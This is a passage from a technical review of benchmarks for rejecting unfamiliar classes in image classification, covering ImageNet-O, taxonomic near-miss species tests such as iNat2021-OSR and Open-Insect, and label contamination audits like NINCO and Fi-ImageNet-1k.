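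The sorites argument is convincing for overlapping labels such as "corn" and "food", but less so where experts have a clear rule for membership. *Abagrotis magnicupida* may look almost the same as *A. alternata*, but that doesn't make it a borderline member of that species. A classifier in use also has to either name the image or abstain, so someone still has to decide which is correct. Measuring the degree of shift can show which images are likely to be difficult to classify, but not whether the classifier should have named them or abstained.

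### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a classifier's errors to select images. They removed examples of the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept the images that received a high MSP, then chose visually clear ones by hand. The resulting set, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 images. As the known classes, they used 200 classes that cover most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories.

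Some ImageNet-O images are clearly near misses. For example, the set includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks similar to triceratops, a known class. Other images come from classes such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper, and the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun. Few people would confuse these with an everyday object, but the ResNet-50 gave them high scores too. Since the selection uses only the classifier's score, it finds hard images whether or not they resemble a known class.

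ImageNet-O has no easy split to compare with the hard images, but Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the images were also hard for other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, performed near chance on the images when MSP was the familiarity score. The researchers concluded that different networks share weaknesses.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O and found that the selection of images was nevertheless unfair to ResNet-50, which came last. Many of the others did quite well. The images can be difficult for networks in general and still be especially difficult for the network used to select them. A researcher who used ImageNet-O to compare ResNet-50 with a newer network would therefore overestimate the improvement.

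The choice of familiarity score introduces a similar bias. Hendrycks and colleagues selected images with a high MSP on a ResNet-50, so MSP is at a disadvantage against any other score on that same ResNet-50.

### Difficulty levels for each classifier

Galil and colleagues accept that difficulty depends on the classifier and build a separate test for each one. Their procedure also works with any familiarity score, although they mostly used MSP:

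1. Take ImageNet-21K and remove the known classes, along with every broader or narrower class.
2. Remove duplicates, and classes that usually appear in the same photograph as a known class, such as the pool table and the pool ball.
3. Remove classes with fewer than 200 images. From each of the others, pick 150 images at random for estimating difficulty and another 50 for testing.
4. Run the classifier on the 150 images and average the familiarity scores. A high average means that the class is hard to reject.
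5. Sort the classes by this average and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbours in the sorted list.
6. Take 11 of these groups, evenly spaced from easiest to hardest, as levels 0 to 10.

The groups in step 5 overlap. For example, six unknown classes with average scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 would form five groups of two, starting with 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.3 and 0.5. The middle group (0.5 and 0.6) would be level 5, and the last (0.8 and 0.9) would be level 10.

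Each level has 50,000 test images, and the images of known classes come from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which also has 50,000. Using separate images to estimate difficulty and to test the classifier prevents a class from counting as hard only because the classifier happened to do badly on a few test images. ImageNet-O doesn't have this safeguard for ResNet-50, because the images that qualified for the dataset are also the test images.

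Galil and colleagues built these tests for all 525 classifiers. Performance fell as the level rose and was close to chance by level 10. One vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did best at every level.

One of the hard classes was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. The two species are 2 hops apart because they belong to the same family but different genera, so a selection limited to 1 hop would have missed this pair. An expert can tell a viceroy from a monarch by the black line across the viceroy's hindwing.

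Galil and colleagues kept such lookalikes in the test by default, but users can remove them if their application does not need the distinction. The same is true of man-made lookalikes such as a cue ball and a ping-pong ball, which differ mainly in what people use them for.

### Near and far groups in OpenOOD

OpenOOD, the shared code base for comparing methods, divides whole datasets into near and far groups. In the original version, Yang and colleagues called a dataset near if it differed from the training data only in its classes, and far if its style was also obviously different. Pictures of clothing therefore counted as near for a classifier of handwritten digits, because they had a plain background similar to that of the digit images.

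Zhang and colleagues changed the rule for ImageNet in version 1.5 because they considered semantic distance hard to define across 1,000 very different classes. Their near group contains a version of the Semantic Shift Benchmark's Hard split, with 49,000 images from 980 classes, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that its creators checked by hand. Zhang and colleagues support this grouping by pointing out that AUROC is often much lower on the near group than on the far group.

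Later papers still use the groups. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that they reflect how hard the classes are for detectors to reject, rather than strict similarity of meaning. Citing the lower near-group scores as evidence that similar classes are harder to reject would therefore be circular. The scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same images.

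### What the two kinds of selection measure

Testers who select unknown classes by hierarchy choose them before testing any classifier, so they can use the results to check whether closer classes are harder. In tests on ImageNet, closer classes were harder, but only moderately. MLS's AUROC was about 6 points lower on the Hard split, and in Kim and colleagues' test, several methods had more trouble with the food classes than with the near misses. Close resemblance probably has a larger effect than these results indicate, because the hierarchy is a rough guide to appearance and both tests include classes that are easy to tell apart by eye.

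Selecting by a classifier's errors ensures that the test is hard, at least for that classifier, but doesn't show why it is hard. An image can get a high score because it closely resembles a known class, as the viceroy does, or because of some quirk of the network, as seems likely for verdigris. It can also score high because it contains a known object or is mislabeled. Selecting for high scores tends to collect images with these last two problems, so the images need especially careful checking.

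Long and colleagues also doubt that the classifier used to set Galil and colleagues' levels can judge unfamiliar images accurately, because it was trained only on the known classes. They prefer to use CLIP, which they assume was trained on enough images to represent all the classes in their test. Their objection matters if someone uses the levels to measure how similar the classes are, but it matters less if the aim is to find where a particular classifier fails, since its errors are what the tester wants to measure.

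Tailored tests also make classifiers harder to compare. If two classifiers each have an AUROC of 55% at level 10, one may be failing on fungi and the other on kitchen tools, because each has its own list of 1,000 hardest classes. Galil and colleagues argue that the levels still allow comparison, since level 5 represents median difficulty for any classifier. The levels are a fair way to compare how badly each classifier does on its own weak points, but they can't show which one handles fungi better.

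Both kinds of selection can fail if the classifier has already seen the unknown classes. Many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Vaze and colleagues note that this pretraining helped a vision transformer in their comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on the full ImageNet collection. Such pretraining may also have helped the vision transformer that did best in Galil and colleagues' study.

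### Choosing a test for deployment or research

Anyone deploying a classifier needs to know which unfamiliar things it will accept. Galil and colleagues' procedure can help answer this if the pool of unknown classes resembles the inputs the classifier will receive. For a moth classifier, the pool could be the other species recorded in the region, instead of ImageNet's mix of animals and objects. Galil and colleagues suggest that the median level may matter most for an entertainment app, while a medical application may need good results at level 10.

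A score on hard classes alone does not predict how often the classifier will wrongly accept unknown images in use. Suppose it accepts 80% of near misses and 10% of other unknown images. If near misses make up 5% of the unknown images at a site, it will accept 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% of them. If near misses make up half, it will accept 45%. The deployer has to estimate this share from local data because none of the ImageNet tests can provide it.

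Comparing how well a new method and an old one reject similar classes requires testing both on the same images, chosen without using either method's scores. Selecting classes by hierarchy meets this condition. Distance to the closest known class is a better rule for choosing near misses than the summed distance used in the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

A deployer choosing between two classifiers also needs to test both on the same classes. One option is to find the hardest classes for each classifier, combine the two lists, and run both classifiers on new images from all of these classes. Neither classifier would then be tested only on classes chosen for its own errors.

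## How are near-miss species chosen, and how much harder are they to reject?

Species work better for near-miss tests than the everyday objects in ImageNet, because all species share the same taxonomic rank and biologists have already worked out which ones are closely related. Testers have chosen unknown species by visible traits, taxonomic distance from the known species, and where the species live.

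### A small set of birds chosen by traits

Besides its ImageNet splits, the Semantic Shift Benchmark has a bird split drawn from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species. Half of the species are known and half are unknown. Vaze and colleagues graded the unknown species as easy, medium or hard using the attribute comparison described earlier. This comparison can distinguish between two species of the same genus that a hop count would rank equally.

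*Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Open-Insect paper, uses only 2,884 test images of known species and 2,910 of unknown ones. If the easy, medium and hard groups are about equal in size, the result for the hard group depends on only about 33 species.

Lang and colleagues point out that CUB also has too few images to train a network from scratch, so testers start with one already trained on another collection, such as ImageNet. That collection may include some of the birds meant to be unknown. A network that learned to recognise a bird during pretraining may later tell it apart from the known species, which it could not do for a species it had never seen. Citing another study, Lang and colleagues note that ImageNet has 269 classes of wild animals that might overlap with the species in iNat2021, the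 collection they used in their own test.

### Unknown species at seven distances

Lang and colleagues avoided pretraining because iNat2021 is much larger than CUB. It has about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, a website where members of the public post sightings. Their test, iNat2021-OSR, has one version for birds and one for insects. In each, they chose the unknown species by working down the taxonomy, as Lang and colleagues describe in their supplement:

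1. Start with the orders. Exempt the fifth of them with the most images, which keeps plenty of data for training.
2. Exempt one order from each group of siblings, so that any order held out still has a known relative at the same level.
3. Hold out some of the remaining orders at random, up to a fifth of all the orders. If too few remain, hold out half of those. The species in these orders are 4 hops from the nearest known species.
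4. Repeat the procedure with families (3 hops), genera (2 hops) and single species (1 hop), each time skipping anything already held out.

For example, if a whole genus of gulls is held out, the nearest known species to each gull in it is in another genus of the gull family, exactly 2 hops away.

The species that remained after these steps, 745 birds and 1,501 insects, became the known classes. Lang and colleagues then took the rest of iNat2021 as more distant unknown species:

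| Hops | What the test holds out | Unknown species, bird version | Unknown species, insect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single species | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Whole genera | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Whole families | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Whole orders | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Other classes in the same phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Other animals | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | Plants and fungi | 4,607 | 4,587 |

They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set of known species, with an average of about 280 photographs per bird species and 270 per insect species. Each species had ten test images. When they compared known and unknown images, they used equal numbers of each by sampling from the larger group.

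### How rejection changes with distance

At 1 hop, MLS had an average AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects across five models, with little variation between models. For birds, a random near miss therefore outscored a random known image about 32% of the time. Averaging the logits of five models raised the AUROC slightly, to 70.1% for birds and 78.0% for insects.

The insect classifier also had higher closed-set accuracy (82.9%) than the bird classifier (67.4%). A classifier that often confuses known birds with one another probably gives many of them modest scores, so a near miss can outrank them without scoring very high. The lower AUROC for birds therefore doesn't necessarily mean that unknown birds resemble known birds more closely than unknown insects resemble known insects.

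The worst errors involved very close relatives. Lang and colleagues show eight bird photographs from the 1-hop set that received the highest MLS. In all eight, the classifier chose a species from the correct genus, assigning it a probability between 0.63 and 1.00. Lang and colleagues say that non-experts would find the differences hard to see.

AUROC generally rose with distance, and the gap between 1 hop and 7 hops was large. Lang and colleagues plot the results for the greater distances without giving exact values. All three kinds of score they tried showed the same general trend, but none was best at every distance.

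The results at middle distances are less reliable than the number of images suggests. The 88 insect species at 4 hops come from only three orders, so if one of those orders looks very distinctive, the 4-hop result will partly reflect that order instead of the distance. The task also changes between 4 and 5 hops. In the bird version, every unknown image shows a bird up to 4 hops, but none is meant to from 5 hops on, so the classifier could in principle reject all the more distant images by learning what birds have in common.

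### The dip at 7 hops

The trend reversed at the greatest distance. Plants and fungi were harder to reject than the animals at 6 hops, although by taxonomy alone they should have been the easiest.

Lang and colleagues suspect that the classifier learns from the plants in the backgrounds of the training photographs. Training rewards it for choosing the correct species, whichever part of the image it uses. If one insect usually appears on a particular kind of flower, the classifier can use the flower to help identify the insect. A photograph of the flower alone might then produce a high logit for that insect.

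Lang and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation. Chen and colleagues' experiment with covered moths gives some related evidence. Accuracy fell to 1.6%, about ten times the rate expected from guessing among 636 species, so the background and the moth's outline held some information about the species, but very little. However, Chen and colleagues did not test photographs of plants, and a background can make an image seem familiar without revealing the species.

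Testing plants and fungi separately would be a simple way to check the background explanation. Fungi probably appear less often than plants in the backgrounds of bird and insect photographs, so if the explanation is correct, fungi should be easier to reject. When the known classes are insects, a tester would also need to look for insects in the plant photographs, because a flower with a known bee on it is not a fair example of an unknown class.

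Whatever its cause, the dip means testers can't assume that the most distant classes will be the easiest to reject. Kim and colleagues' results with food photographs and an ImageNet classifier call for similar caution.

### What random splits hide

Many tests on birds and other closely related classes hold out species at random. Lang and colleagues object that this mixes easy and hard species in one unknown group, and cite the bird test by Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas as an example.

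The number of near misses in a random split depends on how many species of each genus the collection contains. Suppose a tester holds out each species with probability q, and a genus has n species in the collection. The chance that an unknown species from that genus has at least one known species beside it is:

1 − qⁿ⁻¹

If the tester holds out half of the species, this chance is 94% for a genus of five species, 50% for a genus of two, and zero for a genus of one. Small genera are common in these collections. Based on Lang and colleagues' counts, the birds in iNat2021 average about 2.3 species per genus and the insects about 1.7.

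A single AUROC for the whole unknown group then conceals how the classifier handles the near misses. If w is the share of unknown images that are near misses, the overall result is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC for near misses + (1 − w) × AUROC for the others

Suppose classifier A has an AUROC of 60% on near misses and 96% on other unknown species, while classifier B has 75% and 90%. If near misses make up 20% of the unknown images, A scores 88.8% overall and B scores 87%, even though A is much worse on near misses. If near misses make up 60%, B scores higher, with 81% to A's 74.4%.

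A random split can give a useful average when the unknown species in practice resemble a random sample from the collection. But someone monitoring moths at one site will mostly encounter species that live nearby, which tend to be more closely related to the known ones.

### Choosing unknown moths by where they live

Chen and colleagues based Open-Insect on the expectation that unknown species from the same area as the known ones would be harder to reject than species from elsewhere. An earlier test also divided species by geography, with Norwegian vertebrates as the known classes and vertebrates from other countries as the unknown ones, but it was fairly small and covered well-studied animals.

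Open-Insect has a separate moth classifier for each of three regions, covering 2,497 species in north-eastern North America, 2,603 in western Europe and 636 in Central America. Chen and colleagues tested each classifier on three sets of species it does not cover.

For the local set, they enlarged the region slightly, by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, because species generally change more from north to south than from east to west. They listed every moth with at least one record in the enlarged area, then removed the species already among the classifier's classes. The remaining species have all been described and photographed, but they stand in for local moths that are unphotographed or undescribed.

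The second set contains 4,662 Australian species and stands in for moths that people might introduce from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues chose Australia because it is isolated and far from all three regions. The third set has 35,000 images of animals that are not moths, mostly other insects and some arachnids, because these also turn up at monitoring sites.

The table gives the share of species in each set that belong to the same genus as a known species, along with the AUROC for MSP:

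| Region of the classifier | Unknown set | Species from a known genus | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern North America | Local moths | 463 of 617 (75%) | 86.7% |
| North-eastern North America | Australian moths | 553 of 4,662 (12%) | 93.6% |
| North-eastern North America | Non-moths | None | 94.3% |
| Western Europe | Local moths | 323 of 458 (71%) | 86.0% |
| Western Europe | Australian moths | 802 of 4,662 (17%) | 93.2% |
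| Western Europe | Non-moths | None | 94.5% |
| Central America | Local moths | 772 of 1,724 (45%) | 86.7% |
| Central America | Australian moths | 151 of 4,662 (3%) | 88.0% |
| Central America | Non-moths | None | 89.0% |

These results are averages over three training runs. Chen and colleagues gave slightly different figures in the first version of their paper, which were 86.9%, 93.8% and 94.4% for north-eastern North America.

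Local moths were the hardest set in every region. In north-eastern North America and western Europe, they scored about 7 points lower than the Australian moths. For these two classifiers, Australian moths were almost as easy to reject as animals that were not moths.

Chen and colleagues suggest that local moths are harder because more of them are close relatives of known species. They don't report separate results for each hop distance, but a weighted average allows a rough check. Same-genus species make up 58% of the local images in north-eastern North America and 12% of the Australian ones. If same-genus images are as difficult in one set as in the other, and the same is true of the other images, AUROC would have to be about 80% for same-genus moths and 95% for the others to produce the results in the table, a gap of 15 points. The same calculation gives a gap of 19 points for western Europe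 but only 3 points for Central America.

A gap of 15 to 19 points is plausible, given the large differences between distances in iNat2021-OSR. The result for Central America suggests that other factors also matter. The Central American classifier had only about 114 training photographs per species, compared with about 349 in north-eastern North America. It may therefore have been less confident about its known moths, which would lower the results on all three sets. Its local set also had a smaller share of same-genus species, which would raise the local result and could explain why it is as high as in the other regions.

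Photographs from Australia may also differ in their backgrounds or the way people took them. Chen and colleagues reduced these differences by taking the moth images from the same database. In another part of the masking experiment, they blanked out the background instead of the moth in 859 images of known Central American moths and 1,433 of local unknown ones. The AUROC fell from 80.0% to 76.0%, and part of the drop may have come from masks that accidentally removed legs and antennae. The small drop suggests that backgrounds had little effect on the results for local moths, but the test did not include the Australian photographs.

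The local results look better than the 75.3% for insects at 1 hop in iNat2021-OSR, but the tests differ in several ways. Between a quarter and just over half of the local species in Open-Insect are more than 1 hop from any known species, and the tests use different scores. With MLS, the score used for the 75.3%, the classifier for north-eastern North America had an AUROC of only 73.8% on local moths.

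### The field test on Barro Colorado Island

The photographs from Barro Colorado Island provide a more realistic test than the local set, which can only imitate the discovery of new species. Of the 133 unknown species photographed there, 59 are probably new to science and 74 are already described. Chen and colleagues found 25 of the described species in their worldwide list of moths with photographs, and 76% of those were also in their local set. The sample is small, but it supports using moths from neighbouring areas as substitutes for the unknown species at a site.

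In the first version of the paper, the island set also included 27 known species. For each method, Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 95% of the unknown moths in the local Central American set, then applied it to the island photographs. They reported recall (the share of unknown images that a method flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that are unknown).

Six methods had recall of 90.4% to 97.5% and precision of 83.2% to 87.6%, and by the paper's count each detected at least 94% of the probable new species. These results are less impressive than they look because most of the species in the set were unknown. A detector that flagged every photograph as unknown would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of unknown images.

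By species, that share is 133 out of 160, or 83.1%. The share by image is less certain because the paper doesn't give the number of photographs of known species. It is possible to work out a limit from the results. The recall figures fit a total of 197 unknown images, the number in the final version, although the first version describes the whole set as having 191 images. The method with the highest recall, a variant of MSP, flagged 192 of the 197. Its precision of 83.8% means that it also flagged 37 images of known species, so the set must contain at least 37 of them. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have a precision of at most:

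197 / (197 + 37) = 84.2%

Four of the six methods fell below this limit, and a fifth exceeded it by only 0.1 points. If there were exactly 37 known images, the MSP variant flagged all of them. If there were 60, it flagged 62%, which would still be far too many for a monitoring project.

The exception was RMDS, a score based on distances between features, applied to a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. It flagged 183 unknown images and 26 known ones, a precision of 87.6%, so it accepted at least 11 known images that the MSP variant had flagged. This is some evidence that it could tell known from unknown species on the island, but there were too few known images to be sure how large the advantage is.

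Precision would be much lower at a site where most moths belong to known species. If the island set had 37 known images, RMDS flagged 93% of the unknown images and 70% of the known ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 photographs showed unknown species, it would flag about 93 of those 100 and 632 of the other 900. Only 13% of the photographs sent to a taxonomist would show an unknown species.

In the final version, Chen and colleagues instead set each method's threshold to flag fewer than 5% of the known moths in the main Central American test, then measured the share of the 197 unknown island images it flagged. This share does not depend on the mix of known and unknown species. Methods with a higher AUROC on the local set also tended to flag more of the island images, which suggests that the local set is a reasonable guide for choosing a method.

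The final version has no known species in the island set, so it can't measure how often a method would wrongly reject known moths there. The 5% limit comes from database photographs, so if pictures from the island have different lighting or resolution, a classifier might reject more than 5% of the known moths. It might also flag some unknown moths because of those image differences rather than because the species is unfamiliar.

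Some new species on the island may be impossible to detect from any photograph. Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025) compared 22 groups of insects there to study cryptic species, which look the same from the outside as a closely related species and can be told apart from it only by testing their DNA. If the related species is among the known classes, a classifier cannot use visible differences to reject the cryptic one.

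## How can a tester be sure that a near-miss image belongs to no known class?

Cryptic species are a problem for test builders as well as for classifiers. If nobody can tell two species apart in a photograph, nobody can confirm from the photograph alone that it belongs in the unknown group. Most near-miss tests have a milder version of this problem, because wrong labels become more likely as an unknown class gets closer to a known one. For example, someone sorting photographs of *Abagrotis* moths could easily put a known species among the unknown ones.

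Contamination is the presence of known-class objects in a test set meant to hold only unknown ones. Some of it comes from the choice of classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) points out that ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is one of the known classes. In other cases the label is correct, but the picture also contains a known object, like the athlete's T-shirt mentioned earlier. A tester can find overlapping classes by comparing lists of class names, but has to look at each image to find stray objects like the T-shirt.

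### How contamination lowers a perfect score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images labelled unknown, but 200 of them show known classes. A perfect detector scores every truly unknown image below every known one. It scores the 200 mislabelled images like other known images, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it accepts about 190 of them. The tester counts these as errors and records an FPR95 of 19% instead of 0%.

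The AUROC falls too. The detector wins every comparison with the 800 truly unknown images but only half of the comparisons with the other 200:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

If half of the test set were contaminated, the same perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 75%. A tester could easily mistake these results for evidence that near misses are hard to reject. Contamination can also make a worse method look better, because a method that wrongly rejects known objects is scored as correct when it rejects the mislabelled ones.

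### The NINCO audit

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 images from each of 11 test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K classifiers and removed those that contained an object from a known class. In some sets, more than half of the images contained such an object.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, later measured how much difference this cleaning makes. They used EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and reported the best result from 21 rejection methods on each set. The table shows seven of the 11 sets, with the share removed calculated from the number of images left:

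| Test set | Share of the 400 images removed | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 23% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Galil and colleagues' test | 47% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 48% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi | 57% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 62% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
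| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 62% | 30.0% | 7.3% |

Cleaning removed more images from the Easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark than from the Hard split. On the full sets, FPR95 was 3 points higher for the Hard split, and AUROC was slightly lower for the Easy split. On the cleaned samples, the FPR95 gap grew to almost 17 points. The samples are small (151 and 208 images), but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Contamination had hidden much of the difference between near and distant classes, so the modest gap in the original ImageNet results probably understates the effect of closeness.

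In practice, contamination worsens results less than the calculation for a perfect detector suggests. If EVA02-L had accepted 95% of the contaminated images in the Easy split, its FPR95 on the full set would have been about 62%, not 30%. The figures in the table imply that it accepted only about 44% of them, though this estimate is rough, partly because the best method differed between the full set and the sample. The classifier probably gave the contaminated images lower scores than ordinary photographs of known classes because many of the known objects were small or in the background.

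Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which OpenOOD later adopted, to provide a cleaner test. They took the images from outside ImageNet's collection process and inspected each one by hand for objects from known classes. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO.

### ImageNet-OOD and errors in the hierarchy

Yang and colleagues wanted a clean test set from the same source as the known images. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, which they chose in several steps:

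1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader and narrower class. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes ice cream, a known class.
2. Remove everything under "organism". WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and misses some of the links between them. "Herbivore", for example, contains photographs of cattle, but WordNet does not list it as a broader class of "cattle".
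3. Remove classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as part of a known class. If the only known classes were "dog" and "vehicle", a classifier might in effect learn to separate animals from vehicles, and "cat" would then be a doubtful example of an unknown class.
4. Look through images from the remaining classes and keep only classes that people can distinguish from the known ones. This took 20 hours.
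5. Spend another six hours removing individual images that seem mislabelled.

The fourth step catches errors that no rule based on WordNet would find. A viola and a violin look so similar that people need to compare their sizes side by side to tell them apart. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in WordNet, but nearly all the images of both show a diver wearing an aqualung. Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap in Galil and colleagues' test, which counts "basin" as unknown although many "basin" images could equally be labelled "lakeside", a known class.

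These steps make the labels more reliable by leaving out many of the closest classes. ImageNet-OOD has no unknown species, and the third and fourth steps remove some of the most similar objects. The dataset is a good test of whether a classifier rejects new kinds of object, but it doesn't test how the classifier handles the nearest misses. EVA02-L's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 18.8%, close to the NINCO result.

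### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Images from unknown classes also turn up in ImageNet's validation set, where each image is supposed to show a known class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

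The way ImageNet's creators collected labels helps explain these errors. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), they asked annotators to confirm a single proposed label rather than choose among several. An annotator shown a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, and asked whether it is a weasel could easily say yes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used these mistakes to build a near-miss test. Volkov and colleagues had left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues gave annotators five kinds of evidence about each image:

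- a description from GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, which could either choose a known class or suggest a more specific name of its own
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the known classes that Volkov and colleagues' annotators had often chosen when correcting the same original label

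The model's ranking includes known classes that resemble the image, while the list of earlier corrections includes classes that people tend to confuse. One image originally labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with the classes from both lists before they could accept it as unknown.

Two annotators who knew all 1,000 classes first judged each image independently. To call an image unknown, they had to name its class and confirm that no known object was visible anywhere in the picture. If they disagreed, a third annotator reviewed the image with them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. Images that showed no identifiable object, or were too degraded to judge, counted as unresolved.

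| Earlier mark | Images | Unknown class | Known class | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

In an earlier large project to correct ImageNet's labels, annotators judged that some images belonged to none of the 1,000 classes, but 41.6% of those images turned out to contain an object from a known class. A single careful pass is therefore not enough to be sure that an image belongs to no known class.

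Rozumnyi and colleagues left the 980 unresolved images out of both the known and unknown groups. This avoids doubtful labels, but it limits the test to images that people could identify with help. Some of the excluded images may be even closer to a known class, and the results don't cover them.

The final 655 images cover 522 classes. The annotators marked 358 of these images as close siblings of the original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The other 297 include images whose original label is more loosely related to what they show, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley".

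### Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 supervised classifiers, each with 21 rejection methods. The best combination used a classifier built on DINOv3-7B, a network that learned its features from unlabelled images. It still accepted 64.4% of the unknown images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the known ones (a measure called FPR95). Vision-language models, which compare images with class names, also accepted more than half of the unknown images.

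The table gives the best FPR95 from the 21 methods for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k divided by NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% | 2.9 |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% | 3.6 |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 3.8 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues describe their test, Fi-ImageNet-1k, as 3.8 times as challenging as NINCO for leading supervised methods, which is the ratio for EVA02-L. The ratio is much lower for ResNet-50 because it does badly on both sets. FPR95 falls by 42 points on NINCO from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so much of the progress on NINCO did not carry over to the closer images.

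The gap is too large to be explained by the small number of images, because with 655 images the margin of error for FPR95 is just under 4 points either way. Choosing the best of 21 methods after seeing the results makes each figure slightly optimistic.

The difference looks smaller when measured by AUROC. EVA02-L's AUROC was 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3% on an uncleaned set of 50,000 ImageNet images called IN1k-OOD. The audit removed 41% of the images it sampled from IN1k-OOD, and the AUROC on the rest was 91.3%, so contamination probably accounts for much of that set's apparent difficulty.

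### The effect of choosing images that fooled people

Human annotators had accepted every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k as a member of a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it ensures that the images are difficult. It also makes the images unrepresentative of their classes. Suppose one in ten photographs of tayras looks enough like a weasel to fool an annotator, and a classifier accepts 70% of those but only 20% of the others. It would accept 25% of all tayra photographs, but 70% of the photographs in a test made up of the misleading ones. The FPR95 of 64.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a classifier would accept ordinary photographs of these 522 classes.

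Selecting images by human errors is still fairer than selecting them by one network's errors, as ImageNet-O does, because the original ImageNet annotators had no direct connection with any of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

The training set presumably contains similar mistakes, since *From ImageNet to Image Classification* notes that the same procedure produced both the training and validation sets. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. If the training set of about 1.28 million images has the same rate, about 17,000 of its images show unknown classes under known labels. A classifier trained on tayras labelled "weasel" has learned to accept tayras as weasels, so when it gives that answer on the test, it reproduces an error in the training labels. Searching the training set for the 522 classes would show how common these errors are.

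### When pretraining includes the unknown classes

A correctly labelled image can still be a poor test if its class was in the network's pretraining data. Lang and colleagues mention 269 ImageNet animal classes that may overlap with iNat2021, but a tester would have to match them one by one to find out which actually do.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar classifiers. In each pair, one was trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The pretrained classifier did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k in every pair, lowering FPR95 by an average of 4.7 points. The gain ranged from 1.3 points for one vision transformer to 10.7 for another.

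Pretraining could help because the pretraining data included the unknown classes, or because the network learns more useful features from a larger collection. To separate these explanations, a tester could compare the gain on unknown classes that appear in the pretraining data with the gain on those that do not. If the gains are about the same, better features are the more likely cause.

Leaving labels out of pretraining does not solve the problem. If a network learns from millions of unlabelled photographs, its training data may still include many tayras. On the iNaturalist plants, the two DINO classifiers, pretrained without labels, had an FPR95 of 0.9% and 1.4%, about as good as the classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K, had an FPR95 of 31.4%, although it is also an older and smaller network.

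This exposure weakens claims about undescribed species, but a park that uses a pretrained classifier benefits from whatever the network has learned about local wildlife.

### When the image source gives the answer away

A detector can pass tests that mix semantic and covariate shift by responding to an image's source rather than its class. Wang and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet classifier tested on photographs from Places.

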